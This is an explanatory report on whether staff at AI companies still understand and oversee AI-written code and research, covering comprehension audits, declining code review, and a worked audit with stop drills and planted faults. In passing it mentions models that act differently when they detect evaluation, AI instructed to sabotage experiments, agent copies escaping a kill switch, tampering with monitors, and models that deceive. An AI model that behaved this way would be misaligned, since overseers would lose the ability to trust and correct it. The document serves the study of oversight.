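Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Google has said that AI writes 75% of its new code, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman has given a figure of 80%.

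In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported that by August Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development and at least collaborated on more than 90%. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Claude led under 1% in February. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy. To count as leading, it must complete most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. As Bodkin and colleagues point out, a person can do all of that without understanding the work, and the same is true of giving the advance approvals in the UK bill's clause on automated research.

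Claude also did the rating. It studied how staff carried out about 15,000 sampled tasks, and a separate copy assigned the levels, according to IT之家. An auditor could check the ratings by having people redo a random sample. According to the same report, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a person.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday its researchers did. People still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. They also intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. These interventions are some evidence that researchers are paying attention, but a researcher can intervene because a run crashed, without having read any code. Anthropic's staff have been correcting Claude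 less and less often, which the company takes as a sign that the code works, though corrections would also fall if staff had stopped reading the code.

Some staff at AI companies say they now write or read little code themselves. One Anthropic employee had written no code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Bodkin and colleagues quote Selsam (2026), an OpenAI researcher and early developer of Lean, who admits in *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who says staff have no real choice but to ask another copy of the model to read its output, and that people were still reading the code a generation or so earlier. These are individual remarks, and neither company has published how many of its staff read what they approve.

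Anthropic has an automated reviewer read every proposed code change. In the company's test on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. People had missed all of those bugs. Anthropic predicts that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up with Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review is already the bottleneck.

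### What programmers learn when AI helps

People who rarely write code may not learn enough to check it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where both researchers worked. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors and narrowest on questions about reading code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned to find them.

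Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
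| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may just have been more curious. The experiment also took about an hour, so it is weak evidence of what an expert loses over several years. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because people using agents spend less time working out what to ask.

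Other experiments had similar results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse when they later had to work alone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled experiments repeatedly find that people's unaided ability stays the same or falls after AI help. It does not conclude that AI is reducing skills across the workforce, because companies' data on AI use does not record what people learn.

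### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues would make staff understanding a condition of continuing the work. They know of no published assurance scheme for frontier AI that does this. Their auditors would spend months inside a company and need the expertise of its own specialists. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to give outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's, but neither has promised to let them test what staff understand.

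The auditors begin by choosing a contribution, a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as an experiment and its conclusions or a change to how a model learns. A contribution can include hundreds of agent runs, and whoever directed the work and accepted the results answers for all of it. The auditors choose some contributions at random and others because they are important or because few people seem to have looked at them. They study the code and records before telling the team. They can drop a case if the records show that people were closely involved, unless they chose it at random.

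The team then gets short notice of an interview, which might last up to 90 minutes. Team members may use AI to find and display a file, but not to analyse it or compose an answer. Different people can answer different questions, as long as somebody understands each important aspect. They must disclose anything they learned after finishing the work, because the auditors are grading what the team understood when it approved it. The auditors should also watch for cheating. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did in the next pilot, despite explicit warnings.

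The depth of understanding that the auditors require depends on the subject.

| Required understanding | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Deep | Architecture and design, how the code behaves, the process the team followed |
| Familiarity | Key findings, analysis of results |
| Limited | Model internals, root causes of a model's behaviour |

A team can pass, pass conditionally or fail. A conditional pass is for gaps in less important parts, or gaps that a departing colleague left, and the team gets a deadline for closing them. A team with even one critical gap fails.

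Bodkin and colleagues illustrate a failure with a fictional case, which Claude drafted and they edited. A team has built a program that tests many versions of a model and automatically passes the best one to other teams. The team lead explains the design well and says that the program excludes any run that stops early. The auditor asks to see where it does this. The program actually fills in missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win on tests it never took. Nobody on the team knows whether this has happened. Yet colleagues had reviewed every change, and the automatic tests were passing.

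After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including releases for internal use. The pause lasts until the team has closed the gap and the auditors have confirmed the fix. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses its authority to release anything, and the company has to roll back affected releases. If the interview is late, the work is on hold until it takes place. Individuals should face no disciplinary action.

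The team can ask for corrections to the draft report and then appeal to a review board. The board should rely mainly on the record of the original interview, because a new interview would give the team more time to study. Any pause normally stays in force during the appeal.

### How many contributions to audit

The formula for planted errors also gives the number of random audits needed to find at least one failure.

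| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Bodkin and colleagues suggest that 17 audits a quarter would be a modest budget. That is enough to expose a company whose staff don't understand 25% of their work. But if 5% of contributions would fail an audit, there is a 42% chance that all 17 audited contributions pass. Even if all 17 pass, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 16%.

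Ninety audits would take two auditors about 45 weeks at the pace planned for a pilot, and the company would probably have replaced its models by then. The table also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only half, the chance that 17 audits find a failure when the failure rate is 25% falls from 99% to about 90%. Auditors would find failures sooner by choosing contributions that look suspicious, but they could no longer use the results to estimate the company's overall failure rate.

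### Review in open-source projects

AI companies do not publish figures on how well staff understand AI-written work, so Bodkin and colleagues looked in public software for signs of declining attention. They studied 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI, comparing early 2024, before coding agents were in use, with October 2025 to June 2026. In the last three months of that period, at least 17% of proposed changes showed traces of AI. The median increase in the code that regular contributors submitted was 183%.

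Reviewers still looked at about 80% of merged changes that had no trace of AI. The rate was typically eight percentage points lower for changes with such traces, but that gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of contributors. Comments fell much further. By June 2026, AI-assisted changes received 36% as many comments per thousand lines as changes had in early 2024, and other changes received 46% as many.

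The lowest review rates were for 42 "fleet" accounts that had each merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. By 2026, people were reviewing less than 30% of these accounts' changes in most months. Bodkin and colleagues identified the accounts by volume alone, so the data do not establish that AI wrote their code.

Reviewers may not be working any less. If contributors submit 2.8 times as much code and reviewers write 46% as many comments per line, the total number of comments has risen by about 30%. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover different sets of changes, but it fits Bodkin and colleagues' argument that the volume of AI output may overwhelm overseers long before its difficulty does. Comments are also a poor measure of understanding, because a reviewer who fully understands sound code may have nothing to add. Bodkin and colleagues therefore treat a fall in comments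 as a reason to investigate, not as proof that understanding has declined.

### Thresholds, sabotage tests and past defects

Comprehension audits build on a proposal by Lin and colleagues (2026), who argue that there is a "cognitive integrity threshold", a level of understanding below which human oversight is no longer meaningful. They would test people regularly without AI help and have institutions act when understanding falls too low. As Bodkin and colleagues describe it, the proposal does not specify how an AI company should apply the threshold or what work must stop. Understanding may also decline gradually, with no sharp point at which oversight fails, in which case the pass mark would be a choice about how much risk to accept.

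Chan and colleagues (2026) propose testing for faults instead of asking for explanations. In their "oversight red-teaming", a company checks whether its production oversight would notice an AI system instructed to undermine research, for instance by sabotaging experiments. Bodkin and colleagues comment that the proposal seems to emphasise automated oversight more than the people involved. An auditor could include those people by recording whether anybody read the resulting alert and acted on it.

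Chan and colleagues also recommend that companies review past defects, recording how serious each one was, how long it took to find and how closely people and automated reviewers had examined the work. Suppose people read 60% of all changes, and 60% of the serious defects found later were in changes they had read. Their reading would appear to have prevented very little, unless they had chosen to read the riskiest changes. Such a review uses real defects, but it reveals a problem only after they have reached the company's systems.

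### Passing without finding the fault

People can explain a piece of work and still be wrong about it. In another fictional case from Bodkin and colleagues, a model's score on one benchmark swings by six points. An engineer reruns the test with a new random seed on a different machine, gets a normal result and reports only that one. The engineer can list three possible causes of the swing but cannot justify leaving out the first result. The team passes, with a recommendation to be more rigorous.

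Bodkin and colleagues defend this outcome because they want failures to signal clearly that people have lost track of their work, and they think staff will be more honest if errors of judgement don't count as failures. This is reasonable for a test of understanding, but it means a pass gives little assurance that the report is correct. An auditor who wants to know whether the team can find faults still has to plant some. However, the interview can expose faults that nobody planted. It did this with the unfinished runs, but only because the auditor knew enough to ask a good follow-up question.

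Staff may also cram for an audit. Bodkin and colleagues try to make this difficult with short notice, unpredictable follow-up questions and records made during the work. They also hope that a culture without blame will remove the motive, although a team whose failure would delay a major release has a strong one even if nobody gets punished. The two people in Shen and Tamkin's experiment who questioned the assistant about code it had just written scored 86%, which suggests that a few hours with a good model might be enough to prepare. Staff who crammed would then understand the audited work, but the auditor could not assume that they understood the unaudited contributions too, as sampling requires.

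A team could pass the limited tier by explaining exactly how it trained a model, even if it had no idea why the model deceives people. Bodkin and colleagues defend this standard, arguing that nobody can yet explain such behaviour fully and that it would be unreasonable to demand more than the industry knows. A test that every team must fail would indeed be pointless, but under this standard the audit checks only how people run the research and leaves open whether the resulting model is safe. Bodkin and colleagues accept this, describing the audits as an early warning and a brake.

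No company has tried the method. The proposed pilot would involve 22 audits and about 1,000 hours of auditors' time. One target is at least 90% agreement between auditors who grade separately. If the auditors found no gaps, the pilot could not show whether the staff understood their work well or the interviews were too easy.

### Research that people cannot reliably judge

Companies hope to have AI agents do much of their alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems do what people intend. This includes judging whether the next model is safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute argue that the result could be a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. This danger could remain even after an honest and well-run audit.

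Their argument depends on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what an experiment implies about a model's real-world behaviour. Researchers cannot safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm to test whether it would, so they test its honesty or study weaker models, and then have to judge how much the results prove.

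Reviewers can also make mistakes when combining evidence. Suppose five studies each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is one in 100,000. But if all five depend on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all five are wrong is about one in ten. A team could understand each study thoroughly and still overlook the shared assumption.

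People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to find. Training on human approval leaves the errors reviewers are least likely to notice. Agents also make mistakes people would not think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model what the test is for. Agents that share weights and training data may repeat one another's errors. The evidence may also be too extensive for anyone to survey, and some arguments may eventually be too hard for people to follow.

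In most sciences, later work exposes mistakes like these. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research cannot rely on this, because a company might discover the mistake only after deploying a dangerous model. They accept that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. One possible remedy they see is to train agents on tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over. The other is scalable oversight, but they doubt that existing methods such as debate can handle studies whose errors are related.

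Comprehension audits require deep understanding of the code but only familiarity with the findings and analysis, where the mistakes that worry Bowkis and colleagues would occur. An auditor could reduce this weakness by choosing the safety assessment as the contribution to audit. The auditor could ask which studies share models, data or assumptions, and how much of the conclusion would still hold if one of those assumptions were false. A team that had no idea could fail, but a team that had considered the question carefully would pass even if its answer was wrong.

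## A worked audit that combines these tests

A team that can explain its safety assessment in detail may still take nine hours to notice a runaway agent. An auditor of human control therefore needs several tests, each of which covers only part of the duty.

| Test | Meaning of control | Evidence it yields | As the capability gap grows | How a company can game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist of documents (Article 14) | Stop, judge and understand, on paper | Buttons, manuals and training records exist | Unaffected, because it never measured skill | File documents nobody uses |
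| Capability score (bills, OpenAI's proposal) | Capability ceiling | How able the model is | Holds while the score tracks ability | Improve whatever the score misses |
| Stop drill | Stop | Time to notice, decide and halt; share of copies halted | Halting holds, noticing gets harder | Warn the staff on duty |
| Answer before advice (doctors) | Judge | How often wrong advice spoils a right answer | Weakens, because reviewers have fewer right answers to spoil | Tell reviewers to ignore the AI during the test |
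| Planted errors (airports) | Judge | Hit rate and false-alarm rate | Holds only for faults the tester can invent | Plant easy faults |
| Assisted-overseer panel | Judge | Whether reviewers do better than approving everything | Fails once nobody can supply the answers | Send only the best reviewers |
| Gap curve (weak models overseeing strong ones) | Judge | Predicted success at a given gap | Unreliable beyond the gaps tested | Use the favourable end of the error range |
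| Count of independently checked outputs | Judge | Share that a program checks against a reviewed specification | Holds wherever people can write the specification | Classify unchecked outputs as minor |
| Interview on understanding | Understand | Whether staff can explain what they approved | Weakens as the work outgrows the auditor's questions | Cram |

Planted errors and the panel both measure judgement, but an auditor should use the two together. Planting can continue every month in live work, and the panel tests reviewers on the model's own mistakes.

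### The audit

Suppose a security company's model writes 2,000 fixes a month, and writes them better than any of the company's 12 reviewers could. The law requires effective human control, which the regulator takes to mean that staff can stop the model and judge its fixes. The auditor writes down three pass marks before testing. Staff must halt every copy of a misbehaving agent within an hour. The auditor must be 95% confident that staff miss fewer than 15% of planted faults, which allows at most four misses in 60. Staff must also catch at least 80% of the model's own known mistakes.

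The stop drill begins at 2.10 on a Sunday morning, when one agent starts sending dummy files to the auditor's server. An alert reaches the duty engineer after 14 minutes. The engineer orders a stop 22 minutes later, and the switch takes three minutes to halt 118 copies. The bill for computing power lists 120 copies, and the other two are on a test server that the control panel does not cover, so the company misses the first mark. Passing this one drill would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that the company would pass more than 5% of such drills.

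Over the next month the auditor hides 60 faults, each of a different kind, among the ordinary fixes, and software blocks any that a reviewer approves. The reviewers know that an audit is under way and spend nine minutes on each fix instead of their usual four. They catch 57 of the 60, a miss rate of 5%. The upper confidence bound is the true miss rate f at which a result this good would occur only 5% of the time:

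(1 − f)⁶⁰ + 60f(1 − f)⁵⁹ + 1,770f²(1 − f)⁵⁸ + 34,220f³(1 − f)⁵⁷ = 0.05

The four terms are the chances of zero, one, two and three misses, and the solution is about 12.4%. The reviewers therefore meet the 15% mark, but they would have failed a 10% mark, which allows at most one miss in 60. The auditor also slips in 200 fixes that specialists have checked and judged sound. The reviewers reject 14 of these, a false-alarm rate of 7%, so d′ is about 3.1.

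All three misses were among the ten hardest faults, so the upper bound on the miss rate for hard faults is 61%. This bound matters a great deal if a better model's mistakes are mostly hard ones.

For the panel, three outside specialists spend six weeks on 200 fixes from the model's ordinary work that the reviewers have not seen. The specialists or earlier attackers have broken 20 of these fixes, and the auditor counts the other 180 as sound.

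| Who decides | Faulty fixes caught | Sound fixes rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (approve everything) | 0 of 20 | 0 of 180 | 90% |
| Reviewers alone | 8 of 20 | 18 of 180 | 85% |
| Reviewers with the company's tools | 13 of 20 | 9 of 180 | 92% |

With their tools, the reviewers catch 65% of the model's own faults, compared with 95% of the planted ones. The 95% confidence intervals, 41% to 85% and 86% to 99%, do not overlap, so the planted faults were probably easier to catch. The 65% rate is below the 80% mark, but reviewers whose true hit rate was exactly 80% would do this badly about 9% of the time. The auditor can therefore conclude that the company has not shown that its reviewers meet the mark, but not that they fall short of it.

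The last two tests cover proofs and interviews. Of the month's 2,000 fixes, 700 come with a machine-checked proof, and a person has read the specification for 420 of those, or 21% of all fixes. The auditor also picks five fixes at random and interviews the people who approved them. Four teams pass, and one cannot explain how its fix treats links that point outside the folder. With one failure in five, up to 66% of all fixes might fail such an interview. Five passes would have lowered that bound only to 45%.

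### The opinion

The auditor could sign this:

> In one unannounced drill, staff halted 118 of 120 copies of the model within 39 minutes. They did not know about the other two. Reviewers caught 57 of the 60 faults we planted, and we are 95% confident that they miss fewer than 12.4% of faults like these when they spend nine minutes on each fix, about twice their usual time. Using the company's tools, they caught 13 of 20 known faults in the model's own work. An independent program checked 21% of the month's fixes against a specification that a person had read. Four of five teams could explain a fix they had approved. In our opinion, the company can stop the copies it knows about, but it has not shown that its reviewers can judge the model's fixes to the standard we set in advance. This opinion lapses when the company changes the model or the review tools, or replaces more than three reviewers.

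The company's press office would probably prefer other sentences, which the auditor would have to leave out:

- "Reviewers catch 95% of the model's faults." That figure applies to faults people invented.
- "Human review makes the fixes safer." On the panel, reviewers with tools corrected 13 decisions and spoiled nine, a difference that chance could easily explain (p is about 0.52), and the auditor did not measure how much harm each mistake would do.
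- "Staff can stop the model at any time." They had one drill, and two copies kept running.
- "Staff understand what they approve." Five interviews cannot support this.
- "The fixes are safe." The specialists found 20 faults and do not know how many they missed.

The clause on when the opinion lapses follows a recommendation in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) that each finding state its assumptions and expire when one of them fails. The paper warns that a change in a system can make an audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

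### Models and reviewers that notice the test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that joint work with OpenAI has shown that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. This is a bigger problem for tests of models than for tests of overseers. In the imagined audit, the agent in the stop drill followed a script, people wrote the planted faults, and the model had written the panel's 200 fixes before anyone chose them for a test.

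Suppose the auditor had instead ordered 200 new fixes for the panel, and the specialists found six faults in them, compared with 20 in the ordinary ones. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The model might have taken more care because it detected a test, or the new tasks might have been easier. Either way, the auditor should use the ordinary fixes.

The reviewers' own AI tools can still detect the test. A tool might flag planted faults more reliably than real ones because a person's code looks out of place in a file that a model wrote. The auditor can check for this by showing a separate model 100 pairs of faulty fixes, each with one planted fix and one that the company's model got wrong by itself, and asking which is planted. The planted faults blend in if the separate model is right about 50 times, but they are too easy to recognise if it is right 80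 times.

Reviewers notice tests too. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. That is good for customers, but a one-month audit therefore measures reviewers at their most careful. The jump from four minutes to nine in the example shows this effect. A company can largely avoid the problem by planting faults continuously, as some airports do, because its reviewers' behaviour under test is then their ordinary behaviour.

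### Auditors who share the model's blind spots

The specialists may be outmatched as well. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Three people with six weeks would presumably miss some of such a model's mistakes, and those they found would tend to be easier to spot. The reviewers' true hit rate would therefore probably be lower than 65%.

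If the auditor searches for faults with AI tools, those tools may miss the same faults as the reviewers' tools. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. If this holds for security work, buying the auditor's tool from a different supplier offers limited protection, and less as models improve.

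Shared errors make reviewers look better than they are. Suppose a batch contains 100 faults, the reviewers and their tools miss 20, and the auditor's tool also misses 20.

| | Errors independent | Errors correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Faults both miss | 4 | 14 |
| Faults the auditor finds | 80 | 80 |
| Of those, faults the reviewers missed | 16 | 6 |
| Miss rate the auditor reports | 20% | 7.5% |
| True miss rate | 20% | 20% |

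The auditor in the last column has found as many faults as the other auditor and has no sign that anything is wrong. To detect the problem, they need faults that were found without either tool, such as those that attackers exploited. If both tools miss mostly the same ones, the auditor should have specialists search a sample without AI and rely on that sample. The highest assurance level that Brundage and colleagues propose calls for several teams "with no shared dependencies", which would be hard to achieve if every team used one of a few leading models.

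### A licence for one plant

In nuclear power, overseers are tested individually. In the United States, a reactor operator needs a government licence, which requires passing a written examination and an operating test that includes work on a simulator. Testing continues after the operator qualifies. The simulator exercises resemble planted errors, because the examiners know which fault they have introduced and what the operator should do about it.

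A regulator could license people who review AI-written fixes in much the same way. But, as Bodkin and colleagues observe, such regimes certify knowledge of engineered systems whose principles people understand well. Examiners can write a full marking scheme for a loss of coolant, but nobody could write one for every mistake a new model might make. Reactors also change slowly. An American operator's licence covers a specific plant, so by analogy a reviewer's licence should cover a specific model. If the company replaced its model every three months, its 12 reviewers would need 48 examinations a year.

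### Who would do the work

The imagined audit needs security specialists, a statistician, a psychologist who can design experiments, someone who can read formal proofs, and a lead auditor who signs the opinion. Few organisations employ all of them. Brundage and colleagues suggest using subcontractors and consortia when one auditor lacks the expertise. They also set out four AI Assurance Levels. Higher levels give the auditor more access and let outsiders place more confidence in the result. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

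| Level | Typical length | Estimated cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Problems in systems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitors |
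| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways to evade checks |

In January 2026, they described level 1 as the peak of current practice, recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. The imagined audit is closest to level 2, though it also tests people. At that level, auditors assume the company is not actively deceiving them, so a company that sent its hardest fixes to a second office, where nobody reviewed them, could have received the same opinion.

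Independence is as hard to secure as expertise. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets access to their models, and that researchers who probe a model risk losing access. An auditor who wants to be allowed back therefore has a reason to be lenient. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends settling access, conflicts of interest and legal protection in a contract, and suggests rotating auditors so that they do not become too familiar with the company. At level 3, *Frontier AI Auditing* would require funding from a source other than the audited company. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) discusses one way to arrange this, a common fund that pays qualified auditors.

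The main existing standard is AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published in December 2025. It is a voluntary checklist of minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. According to Bodkin and colleagues, it covers access to AI systems, data and documents but does not require access to the people who build the systems. An evaluator could apparently meet AEF-1 without speaking to a single reviewer. In an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the forum also called for candid one-to-one conversations with staff, access equal to that of highly privileged employees, and protection from retaliation.

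*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1 is full of loopholes. One of its questions covers only evaluators who "simultaneously" work for the company or a direct competitor, so it misses someone who resigned last month or has a job offer. In Bak-Coleman's example, METR answered "No" to this question for its assessment of Anthropic, although one evaluator was discussing a job there. The evidence apparently comes from METR's own disclosure page, so readers could learn of the conflict, but the checklist did not require METR to treat it as one. The journal *PNAS* counts interests from the previous 48 months, and adding a similar period to AEF-1 would be an easy improvement.

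OpenAI's first outside assessments show that a company can promise assessors more access than its contracts give them. On 16 November the company named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment evaluations. Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the work because nobody forced OpenAI to allow it. The stated aims of the Apollo and Transluce projects concern models and the tests OpenAI runs on them, and neither project includes planting faults to see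 whether OpenAI's staff catch them.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the six companies promised to hire outside auditors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls that monitor models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. The Khanna and SAFE proposals would instead put auditors or government evaluators inside companies by law.

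A stop drill would fit the third layer well because it tests whether monitoring leads anyone to act. Planted faults and interviews would fit only if the companies count human review as one of their controls, which the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, do not require.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed.

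| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement, under which the companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Taken literally, that is a different job from assessing whether the controls work. An auditor who monitors the models becomes one of the overseers and would later have to judge their own monitoring.

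Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company can meet the first deadline by signing a contract on New Year's Eve. Its board committee might meet a month later, while specialists who needed six weeks to find the faults in 200 fixes were still looking.
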